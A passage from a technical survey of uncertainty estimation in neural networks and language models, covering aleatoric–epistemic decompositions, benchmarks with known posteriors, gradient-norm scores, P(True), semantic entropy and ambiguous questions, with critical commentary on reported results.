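| Anything from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.666 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Anything from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.617 | 0.030 | 0.013 |

Someone who considers every bias possible knows less about the coin than someone who knows that it has two heads or two tails, yet has a lower epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. They also think that two equally wide ranges should give the same value, which the last two rows don't. (They report the last value as twice the one above it, but the exact difference is only about a tenth.)

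They also doubt that the two parts should add up to the total. Before any data arrive, the total and the epistemic part should arguably both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even for a fair coin.

A good reply to the complaint about ignorance is that mutual information concerns uncertainty about the next toss, not about the bias. Someone who learned the exact bias would still have 0.5 nats of uncertainty about the toss on average, so learning it removes only 0.193 nats. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, learning which removes all uncertainty about the toss. Kirsch defends the measure on similar grounds, as an estimate of how far additional data could reduce the uncertainty of predictions.

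This reply holds only on average. If the unknown coin turns out to be fair, more tosses will remove none of the 0.693 nats of total uncertainty, and if it has two heads, they will remove all of it. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore treat mutual information as an estimate of the long-run reduction that can be very inaccurate when data are scarce. In their simulations, mutual information was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters, which they suggest is why it works well for choosing which examples to label.

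Variance-based measures avoid one of the objections. The variance is 0.013 for both narrower ranges, and *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that a measure which adds up such variances over the classes is unaffected by shifts of this kind. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also uses variance and adds two more properties to the list of requirements. But variance is still lower for complete ignorance of the bias (0.083) than for the choice between two heads and two tails (0.250). Using variance also makes the softmax problem worse. In the example with the two images, the variance differs by a factor of about 180, compared with 14 for mutual information.

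### Are two kinds enough?

Bickford Smith and colleagues also object to dividing uncertainty into two kinds. They found that researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" for at least four quantities, which can all differ: the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, the uncertainty a model would have after unlimited data, and the average entropy of its current predictions. "Epistemic uncertainty" has a similar range of meanings.

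They propose starting from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the lowest expected loss under the model, which is the variance for squared error and the entropy for logarithmic loss. The reducible part is the expected fall in this loss after more data, so it depends on which data someone collects. A million more photographs of streets in daylight may do little for predictions at night. Since nobody can collect unlimited data, they recommend estimating the benefit of a realistic amount.

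Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, keep the two parts but derive them from the loss instead of from a list of desirable properties. They draw outcomes from the model's predictions, measure how badly the true probabilities would have predicted them, and split the average loss into three terms:

expected loss = bias + epistemic part + aleatoric part

Logarithmic loss gives mutual information and average entropy, while squared error gives the variance measures. On this view, entropy and variance can give different results for the same input and both be correct.

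The split also depends on what the user plans to deploy. When two networks contradict each other, their disagreement counts as epistemic if the user will pick one of them. If the user will instead deploy their average as a single model, the disagreement becomes part of that model's entropy and counts as aleatoric.

This explains where the measures come from, but it doesn't show whether a network's estimates are accurate. Computing the bias term requires the true probabilities, which are usually unknown. Changing the loss doesn't guarantee that the two uncertainties can be separated either, since the other decomposition that Mucsányi and colleagues tested comes from the same general family.

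### Tests with known answers

The benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues, in which artificial targets make the correct posterior computable, avoids this problem. They generated targets from three families of random functions, with four patterns of noise and two patterns of gaps in the data. With 13 datasets, this makes 312 tasks. For squared error, they define the true epistemic uncertainty as

posterior variance + (posterior mean − prediction)²

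The posterior here is the correct one, not the network's own. Suppose it has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the network predicts 13. The epistemic uncertainty is then 1 + 9 = 10. An ensemble whose members all predict between 12.9 and 13.1 would give a variance of at most 0.01.

The rank correlation with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic estimates and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric ones. VLGP, a kind of Gaussian process, and a version of SNGP with a learned noise level did best on both. The ranking of the methods changed little between families of functions, although methods did somewhat better on functions that matched their assumptions.

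Wizgall and colleagues could also compare the correlation between a method's two estimates with the correlation between the two true values. A positive excess in the table means the estimates are more strongly correlated than the true values.

| Method | Correlation between estimates | Excess, if epistemic means posterior variance | Excess, if it also includes the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
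| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

The true posterior variance had an average correlation of 0.42 with the true noise, so even perfect estimates of the two would be correlated. Compared with that, ensembles and dropout were hardly entangled. One likely reason for the contrast with ImageNet is that these were regression tasks, where a network can output its noise estimate as a separate number, whereas a classifier's two estimates both come from softmax probabilities. The least entangled methods did not give the most accurate estimates.

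They also trained the methods on white wine data and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could detect red wines. SNGP and VLGP did this almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.98, and the ensemble reached 0.97. But red wines lie far from white ones in the data, and a simple distance measure did just as well. When Wizgall and colleagues compared only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the ensemble did best with 0.67, while SNGP and VLGP fell to 0.55 and 0.53. A method's rank at detecting unfamiliar inputs can therefore depend more on the choice of inputs than on how well it estimates uncertainty.

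Spectral normalisation made little difference in most of the DDU experiments but helped more here. For four methods that compute epistemic uncertainty from one network's features, it raised the correlation with the truth by 0.10 to 0.11. It had no effect on ensembles or dropout, which rely on disagreement between predictions. The benchmark contains only regression on tables of numbers, so it doesn't test whether the same holds for image classifiers.

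### Nineteen combinations in medical images

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) paired four ways of modelling ambiguity with five ways of handling model uncertainty: dropout, two versions of SWAG, ensembles, and no method. Three of the four ambiguity models can draw several plausible outlines of the same object, and the fourth is an ordinary softmax network. They tested 19 of the 20 combinations, leaving out the softmax network with no method for model uncertainty because it always gives the same output. The images were lung scans, scans of throat tumours and photographs of retinas, each with outlines by four or five experts.

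If the two parts measure what they should, the epistemic part should be best at detecting altered images or images from another camera, the aleatoric part should best match disagreement between experts, and the total should be best for calibration. For most combinations and tasks, the expected estimate performed best. But the choice of ambiguity model also affected the detection of unfamiliar images, which suggests that the parts were not fully separate.

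An ensemble of ordinary softmax networks was the best choice overall. Its average rank among the 19 combinations was 1.6 on the tumour scans and 2.5 on the retinas. On the lung scans its average rank was 4.8, behind an ensemble of diffusion models at 3.7. More elaborate models of ambiguity therefore brought little benefit when an ensemble was already used.

The epistemic part averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric part in every combination that modelled both. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to the collapse that Kirsch described, but they didn't vary the size of the networks to check. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding it to the total didn't help. JUCAL, which stretches the disagreement before the softmax, did improve text classifiers, so the correction may need to be applied at that stage.

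### Separate outputs for each uncertainty

If the trouble comes from computing both estimates from the same probabilities, a network could compute them from separate outputs. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, using text classifiers that first predict simple concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. Several small output networks, or heads, predict the concepts, and their disagreement is the epistemic estimate. For the aleatoric estimate, another head learns to predict how much human annotators disagree.

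On restaurant reviews, this aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with annotator disagreement, compared with 0.35 for a deep ensemble. But the ensemble was not trained on disagreement labels, so the comparison mostly shows how much those labels help. The epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.25 with errors, compared with 0.20 for the ensemble. Accuracy was 68.2 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent for the ensemble.

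In a follow-up, *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) train both estimates directly, giving each uncertainty its own weights and loss on top of a language model whose weights stay fixed. One head learns to predict the size of the concept errors and the other the entropy of the annotators' labels. They train the two separately because Tomov and co-authors showed that different mixtures of ignorance and ambiguity can lead to the same predicted probabilities, so no formula applied to those probabilities alone can tell the mixtures apart.

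Across five datasets, the rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. The training loss included a penalty on correlation, but without it the correlation on the restaurant reviews was still only 0.12 to 0.23, so the separate heads account for most of the reduction there. It isn't clear that a value near zero is desirable, because the true values in Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark had a correlation of 0.42.

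Better evidence comes from questions with several possible answers. As ambiguity increased from low to high, the epistemic estimate's AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.73 to 0.53 with an ensemble, which is close to guessing, but only from 0.76 to 0.65 with separate heads.

However, Mukherjee and colleagues train the epistemic head to predict what they call reducible error, which is the difference between the predicted probability and a label of 0 or 1. Ambiguity also increases this difference. If 60 per cent of annotators would say yes, a perfect model predicts 0.6. Its error is 0.4 when the label is yes and 0.6 when it is no, or 0.48 on average, and more data would not reduce it. A head that learned this target perfectly would still report high epistemic uncertainty for a concept that the model already predicted as well as possible.

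Their test with more training data doesn't settle the matter. With four times as much data, the size of the gradient for the epistemic head fell by 6 per cent, which they interpret as a sign that the uncertainty is reducible. But the gradient's size is a property of the training process, and the epistemic estimate could have behaved differently. Kendall and Gal tested this more directly by measuring the epistemic estimates as the training data grew.

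## Gradient norms and self-assessment in language models

Mukherjee and colleagues trained extra parts of a network to estimate each kind of uncertainty. Grünefeld and colleagues estimate both kinds from a finished network, using only its output probability and one gradient. They designed the method for large language models, where training an ensemble costs too much for most people. Under two assumptions, their gradient score is proportional to the variance of the prediction under the posterior, so a self-evaluation score can also be an approximate Bayesian estimate.

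### The delta method

Let θ* be the trained weights and p(θ) the probability that a network with weights θ gives to a particular answer. Let g be the gradient of p at θ*. For weights close to θ*,

p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + g · (θ − θ*)

The first term is a constant, so all the variance comes from the second. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights under the posterior, then

Var(p) ≈ gᵀ Σ g

Statisticians call this the delta method. Suppose a network has two weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and g is (0.3, 0.4). If the weights are uncorrelated, the variance of p is 0.01 × (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.0025, so its standard deviation is 0.05. If their correlation is −0.9, errors in one weight mostly cancel errors in the other, and the standard deviation of p is 0.018.

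A language model has billions of weights, so nobody can store Σ, let alone estimate it well. Grünefeld and colleagues assume that all weights have the same variance σ² and are uncorrelated. The formula then becomes

Var(p) ≈ σ² ‖g‖²

They use ‖g‖² as the epistemic estimate because σ² is the same for every input and so doesn't affect how a model's predictions rank. For the aleatoric estimate, they use p(1 − p), the first term of the variance decomposition, computed at the trained weights.

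This gradient is closely related to the one that Oberdiek and colleagues used. Their loss is L = −log p, where p is the probability of the predicted class, so its gradient is −∇p / p. Therefore

∇p = −p ∇L

and the new score is p² times the squared norm of the old one. We can also write the gradient in terms of the log-odds z = log(p / (1 − p)):

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇z

The epistemic estimate is thus ‖∇z‖² times the square of the aleatoric estimate, p(1 − p). That square is about 44,000 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.7, so a confident error still gets a low epistemic estimate unless the log-odds z are extremely sensitive to the weights.

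The idea is much older than deep learning. In 1990, Denker and LeCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, gave the variance of a network's output as

Σᵢ gᵢ² / (β hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the curvature of the loss for weight i and β expresses overall confidence in the training data. A weight with high curvature has a low variance, because changing it would quickly make the fit worse. If every weight has the same curvature, the formula reduces to a constant times ‖g‖². MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, included error bars on both weights and outputs in a broader Bayesian treatment.

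Denker and LeCun also proposed combining these error bars with the network's outputs. They would run the network on a separate set of labelled examples and classify a new input by the labels of examples with similar outputs. They would treat each output as a blurred region, with its error bar setting the amount of blur. This combined output scores with model uncertainty 28 years before Oberdiek and colleagues suggested doing so, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for the method.

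### Equal variances

The assumption of equal variances discards information about how much data the network was trained on. Suppose a network predicts tosses of two fair coins, using a separate weight for each coin that equals the log-odds of heads. The gradient of p, the predicted probability of heads, is 0.25 for each coin, and its square is 0.0625. If the training data contain 100 tosses of the first coin and 10,000 of the second, the posterior variance of p is about 0.0025 for the first and 0.000025 for the second. The gradient score is the same for both, although the model uncertainty differs by a factor of 100.

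Grünefeld and colleagues reply that the alternatives to assuming equal variances can be worse. Estimating the variances requires the training data, which the developers of language models rarely release, and using other text can give misleading results. They show this with a small network that separates two rings of points. The problem is symmetric, so average uncertainty should be about equal in the top and bottom halves of the plane. The ratio between the halves was 1.06 with equal variances, but 0.05 when they estimated the curvature from the top half of the data and 19.1 when they used the bottom half.

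They also fine-tuned a language model to sort messages into 20 newsgroups and compared each method's ranking with one based on curvature from all the topics. The rank correlation was 0.979 with equal variances, and between 0.920 and 0.962 with curvature from a single group of topics, such as science. Curvature from a representative sample gave 0.984. However, the reference calculation included a prior with equal variances, which built in some of the agreement.

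The theoretical argument is that equal variances become more realistic as networks grow. With a prior, the variance in a direction is roughly 1 / (curvature + λ), where λ is the strength of the prior. If λ is 1, directions with curvatures of 0.001 and 0.01 have nearly equal variances, 0.999 and 0.990. Most directions in a large network have such low curvature, but a direction with a curvature of 99 has a variance of 0.01.

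These few exceptions may matter a lot. The curvature comes largely from the gradients of the training examples, and Seleznova and colleagues found that the gradients of familiar inputs lie in a small number of directions. The data determine those directions well, so a true Bayesian estimate of uncertainty would be low for such inputs. The squared norm weights every direction equally, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

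### Wang and Ji's version

Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, reached a similar score for image classifiers. They compute a gradient for every class:

REGrad = Σ_c √p_c · ‖∇ log p_c‖²

ExGrad, described above, weights each class by its probability. Wang and Ji use the square root of the probability, which gives unlikely classes more influence, so a class with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.1. They also give later layers more weight, and they smooth the gradients by averaging them over slightly noisy copies of the image. The amount of noise is a setting of the method and is unrelated to the camera's precision.

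They justify the score by arguing that with unlimited training data, the posterior approaches a narrow normal distribution with equal variances. The posterior does become narrow under suitable conditions, but it generally keeps its shape, so a weight that is ten times as uncertain as another after many examples will still be about ten times as uncertain after a hundred times as many. Their result for limited data also requires far more examples than the square of the number of weights, so a network with a million weights would need more than a trillion images.

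In their experiments, the full method detected unfamiliar images well. With a network trained on CIFAR-100 and shown images of house numbers, the method reached an AUROC of 88.1 per cent, compared with 80.0 for ExGrad, 80.1 for a Laplace approximation and 53.4 for softmax entropy. The softmax entropy result was unusually low, as Mukhoti and colleagues measured 77.4 on the same pair of datasets.

The advantage nearly disappeared when Wang and Ji tested how well the scores predicted errors. They measured how accuracy rose as they discarded the most uncertain predictions, on a scale where higher is better. Their method averaged 0.904 over four datasets, compared with 0.902 for entropy and 0.897 for ExGrad. Entropy was slightly better on CIFAR-100. Gradients therefore added very little to the softmax output for predicting errors, as in the digit experiments.

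### A check against the posterior

Grünefeld and colleagues tested their approximation more directly on small artificial problems. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that uses gradients to make long moves through weight space, and compared the variance of the predictions with the squared gradient norm. The table also includes their results, where reported, for the Laplace approximation, which uses the measured curvature.

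| Problem | Rank correlation, squared gradient norm | Rank correlation, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, opposite quadrants | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Several classes, clusters | 0.97 | – |
| Several classes, spirals | 0.91 | – |
| Several classes, rings | 0.97 | – |
| Regression, straight line | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression, curve | 0.81 | 0.97 |

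Measuring the curvature hardly helped in classification. Even the low value of 0.44 can't be due mainly to the assumption of equal variances, since the Laplace approximation did almost as badly.

These results may overstate how well the gradient score works. By the delta method, the true variance is roughly the square of p(1 − p) times the variance of the log-odds, and the gradient score contains the same factor. Both are therefore high near the class boundary and low elsewhere, so they would correlate even if ‖∇z‖ contained no useful information. Grünefeld and colleagues don't report how well p(1 − p) alone tracks the HMC variance.

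Regression has no such factor, and there the assumption clearly failed on the curve. Curvature ranged from 1 to 14,648 across directions, and using it raised the rank correlation from 0.81 to 0.97. On the straight line, curvature varied only about threefold, and both methods were almost perfect.

They also varied the size of the network. For networks too large for HMC, they switched to a different problem, with clusters of points, and used variational inference as the reference. The last column gives the ordinary correlation, which measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line.

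| Number of weights | Rank correlation with HMC | Rank correlation with variational inference | Ordinary correlation with variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.97 | – | – |
| 132 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 1,284 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 4,612 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 17,412 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 266,244 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 1,065,012 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 67,174,404 | – | 0.98 | 0.70 |

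Agreement with HMC was best for the smallest network, fell at middle sizes and partly recovered at larger ones. Grünefeld and colleagues describe the trend as "monotonically improving" and expect agreement to keep improving up to the size of language models. But in the last column, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.70 as networks grew from 266,000 to 67 million weights. The variational reference also treats all weights as uncorrelated, so it shares half of the assumption under test. These experiments don't establish that the approximation holds for a model with billions of weights, though it may well.

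### P(True) and semantic entropy

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Grünefeld and colleagues average the probabilities of the chosen tokens and take the gradient of that average. If two tokens both have the gradient (1, 0), the squared norm of their average gradient is 1, but if their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 0.5. Long answers whose tokens depend on unrelated weights therefore tend to have low scores.

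They compared this with three scores that use the same model's answers. In P(True), which Kadavath and co-workers proposed in 2022, the model judges its own answer. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) gives a typical prompt, which contains the question, several of the model's other answers labelled as "brainstormed ideas", and the answer to be judged. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "true" in its verdict. In verbalized confidence, a simpler method, the model states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

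Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning. One samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers, eight of which mean one thing and two another. The semantic entropy is 0.50 nats. Naive entropy, the third score, would count each wording as a different answer, which gives 2.30 nats.

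All of these are self-evaluation scores, since they come from one trained network. Semantic entropy is computed from answers that vary while the weights stay fixed, so it belongs with the aleatoric part of the entropy decomposition, even though researchers often use it to detect gaps in a model's knowledge.

### Factual questions and common misconceptions

Grünefeld and colleagues tested the scores on four fairly small language models and two sets of questions. TriviaQA contains questions about facts, such as the title of Michael Jackson's 1988 autobiography. TruthfulQA contains questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, that invite a popular but false answer. Another language model judged whether each answer was right. The table gives the AUROC for predicting these judgments, averaged over the four models.

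| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Naive entropy | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Output estimate, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Output and gradient estimates | 0.61 | 0.63 |

P(True) was clearly the best on factual questions, reaching 0.72 even with OLMo, the smallest model, which has about a billion weights. On TruthfulQA, it was not much better than guessing. A model that has learned a misconception will probably also rate it as true when asked to check its answer, and Grünefeld and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA targets this weakness.

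The combined estimate did best on TruthfulQA, but most of its lead over P(True) came from the output probability. Adding the gradient raised the average from 0.60 to 0.63, and results varied widely between models.

| Model, on TruthfulQA | P(True) | Output estimate | Gradient estimate | Output and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
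| OLMo | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Adding the gradient helped on two models and slightly hurt on the other two. Grünefeld and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant (p = 0.018) on TruthfulQA but not on TriviaQA. With only four models, it is hard to predict whether the gradient would help on other models.

A detector also has to be fitted to each model separately. Detectors fitted to one to three of the models and tested on the fourth had an average AUROC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. On Phi-4, the relationship between gradient size and errors was the reverse of what the detector had learned from the other models. The unknown constant σ² differs between models, and dividing by the size of the weights didn't solve the problem.

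The gradient's main practical advantage is speed. Computing it took between 0.06 and 0.15 seconds per answer, while P(True) took 3 to 7 seconds and semantic entropy 5 to 11, mostly because those two methods need extra sampled answers. However, the gradient requires access to the model's weights, which the developers of the strongest models keep private, while verbalized confidence only requires being able to prompt the model.

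### Would the gradient improve self-assessment?

The rank correlation between P(True) and the gradient estimate was about −0.2 on both sets of questions. A negative correlation is expected, because P(True) measures confidence and the gradient measures uncertainty. For individual models, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to −0.27. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the two scores contain largely different information and call the gradient "complementary".

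The paper does not test whether combining the gradient with P(True) improves error prediction. None of its detectors uses both, even in the appendices. One table has rows labelled "pooled", but these combine the questions from all four models to compute a single correlation. On TriviaQA, the gradient's AUROC was only 0.52, so its low correlation with P(True) could mean that it carries little information about errors.

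If P(True) and the combined output-and-gradient estimate each follow bell curves with equal spread for right and wrong answers, and are independent within each group, the best combination of the two would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.69 for P(True) alone, and 0.64 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.63 for the better single score. These improvements are small, but a detector with both scores could do fairly well on both kinds of question, whereas each score alone does poorly on one of them.

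Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, did successfully combine two of the other ideas. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning, as for semantic entropy.
3. Turn the groups into the options of a multiple-choice question.
4. Ask the model to choose, and use the probability of each option as its confidence in that answer.

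Because the options share the probability, the model can't assign high confidence to two contradictory answers, as it can when P(True) judges them one at a time. In the reported results, the method beat the baselines consistently across several models and datasets, and it was competitive with as few as two extra samples. It still relies on one model's judgement of its own answers, so a misconception could go undetected if the model both produces the false answer and prefers it to the alternatives.

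### Uncertainty during a chain of reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty throughout this text and combined gradient and output scores. At each token, they computed the entropy over the whole vocabulary, the squared gradient norm, and p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. They also computed versions of all three for the model's final answer, given the text so far.

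This produced six series of numbers for each response. They summarised each series with five numbers: its average near the beginning, in the middle and near the end, plus the slope of a fitted line and how well that line fitted. A logistic regression then used these 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer was right. The table gives the AUROC on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first four columns of results use only the next-token series, and the last also uses the final-answer series.

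| Model | Entropy | p(1 − p) | Gradient | All three | All six series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.717 | 0.705 | 0.778 | 0.781 | 0.783 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.684 | 0.679 | 0.757 | 0.754 | 0.758 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.788 | 0.786 | 0.738 | 0.787 | 0.807 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.703 | 0.615 | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.786 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.723 | 0.717 | 0.549 | 0.722 | 0.727 |

The gradient was the best single measure on three of the five models, although the paper describes it as slightly less predictive than the other two. Pooling the three next-token measures clearly improved on the best of them only for DeepSeek R1, by 0.03. On the other models, the difference was at most 0.003 in either direction. Pooling was still useful because nobody would have known in advance that the gradient would be best on Llama 3.1 and worst on Qwen 3.

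These AUROC values are much higher than those for short answers, and the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.801 on one model. Results on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, were less consistent. The AUROC with all six series was 0.80 on Llama 3.1 but only 0.52 on Qwen 2.5. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues didn't include P(True) or report the pooled result without gradients, so it isn't clear how much the gradients add to the other two measures combined.

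It seems odd that the gradient for the final answer was usually smaller when that answer was wrong. The paper interprets this as a sign that the training data supported the wrong answer better than the right one. But as the example with the two coins shows, a small gradient doesn't imply a lot of data. Length is another possible explanation. Averaging the gradients of many unrelated tokens gives a smaller norm, so if wrong answers tended to be longer, their gradients would be smaller regardless of the training data.

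### When several answers are right

All of these tests mark an answer as either right or wrong. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) studies questions with several acceptable answers, using two new datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, that include the correct probability of each answer. It reports that existing uncertainty estimates worked well on unambiguous questions but performed close to random on ambiguous ones.

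A simple example shows why. The error in the table is the KL divergence from the correct distribution to the model's.

| Correct distribution | Model's probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.105 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.511 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 |

When only one answer is right, any probability on other answers is a mistake, so higher entropy goes with a larger error. When two answers are equally right, a perfect model splits its probability evenly between them, so its entropy is higher than that of a model that puts all its probability on one. On a mixture of both kinds of question, entropy alone doesn't show whether a model has learned that two answers are right or is guessing between them.

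This does not necessarily conflict with Grünefeld and colleagues' view that their estimates are most useful on questions with a broad range of acceptable answers, such as those in TruthfulQA. Their best result on TruthfulQA was only 0.63, and both entropy scores were close to chance. The test also concerns whether one particular answer is acceptable, not whether the model's probabilities match a correct distribution.

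### Unclear questions as uncertain inputs

A question can also have several answers because it is unclear. The 2025 survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* calls this "input uncertainty" and classes it as aleatoric, because even a perfect model could not settle on one answer. But the user can often remove this uncertainty by rephrasing the question, so it is irreducible only while the question stays the same.

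Unclear questions can make uncertainty scores too low. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model often picks one interpretation arbitrarily and answers with apparent confidence. Repeated samples then agree, so uncertainty scores based on consistency are low. Scores based on token probabilities can also be low, because a vague answer that fits several interpretations gets a high probability. With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, uncertainty scores were lower for unclear questions than for clear questions that the model got wrong.

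By contrast, clear questions with several correct answers raise the uncertainty scores of correct responses, which makes these harder to tell from wrong ones. A single threshold can therefore reject good answers to these questions and accept unjustified answers to the other kind.

One remedy is to vary the question as well as the answer. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a study of medical questions, describes methods that generate several clarified versions of a question and measure how much the answers change. This resembles running an image network on noisy copies of a photograph, with possible meanings in place of possible pixel values. The entropy decomposition also carries over:

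H(average over versions) = average of H(each version) + mutual information

The mutual information is now between the answer and the version of the question. Suppose a question has two equally likely readings. If the model is certain of a different answer for each reading, the total entropy is 0.693 nats, all of it due to the unclear question. If the model is split evenly between the same two answers for both readings, the total is still 0.693 nats, but clarifying the question would not reduce it. In the first case the system should ask the user what they meant, and in the second it should look for more information.

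The method works only if the generated versions cover the meanings the user might have intended. It also takes several runs of the model, which is a problem for a medical system that has to respond quickly. Self-assessment may flag unclear questions with less computation. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that with some models, verbalized confidence detects these questions better than the other scores do, even when the prompt doesn't mention ambiguity.
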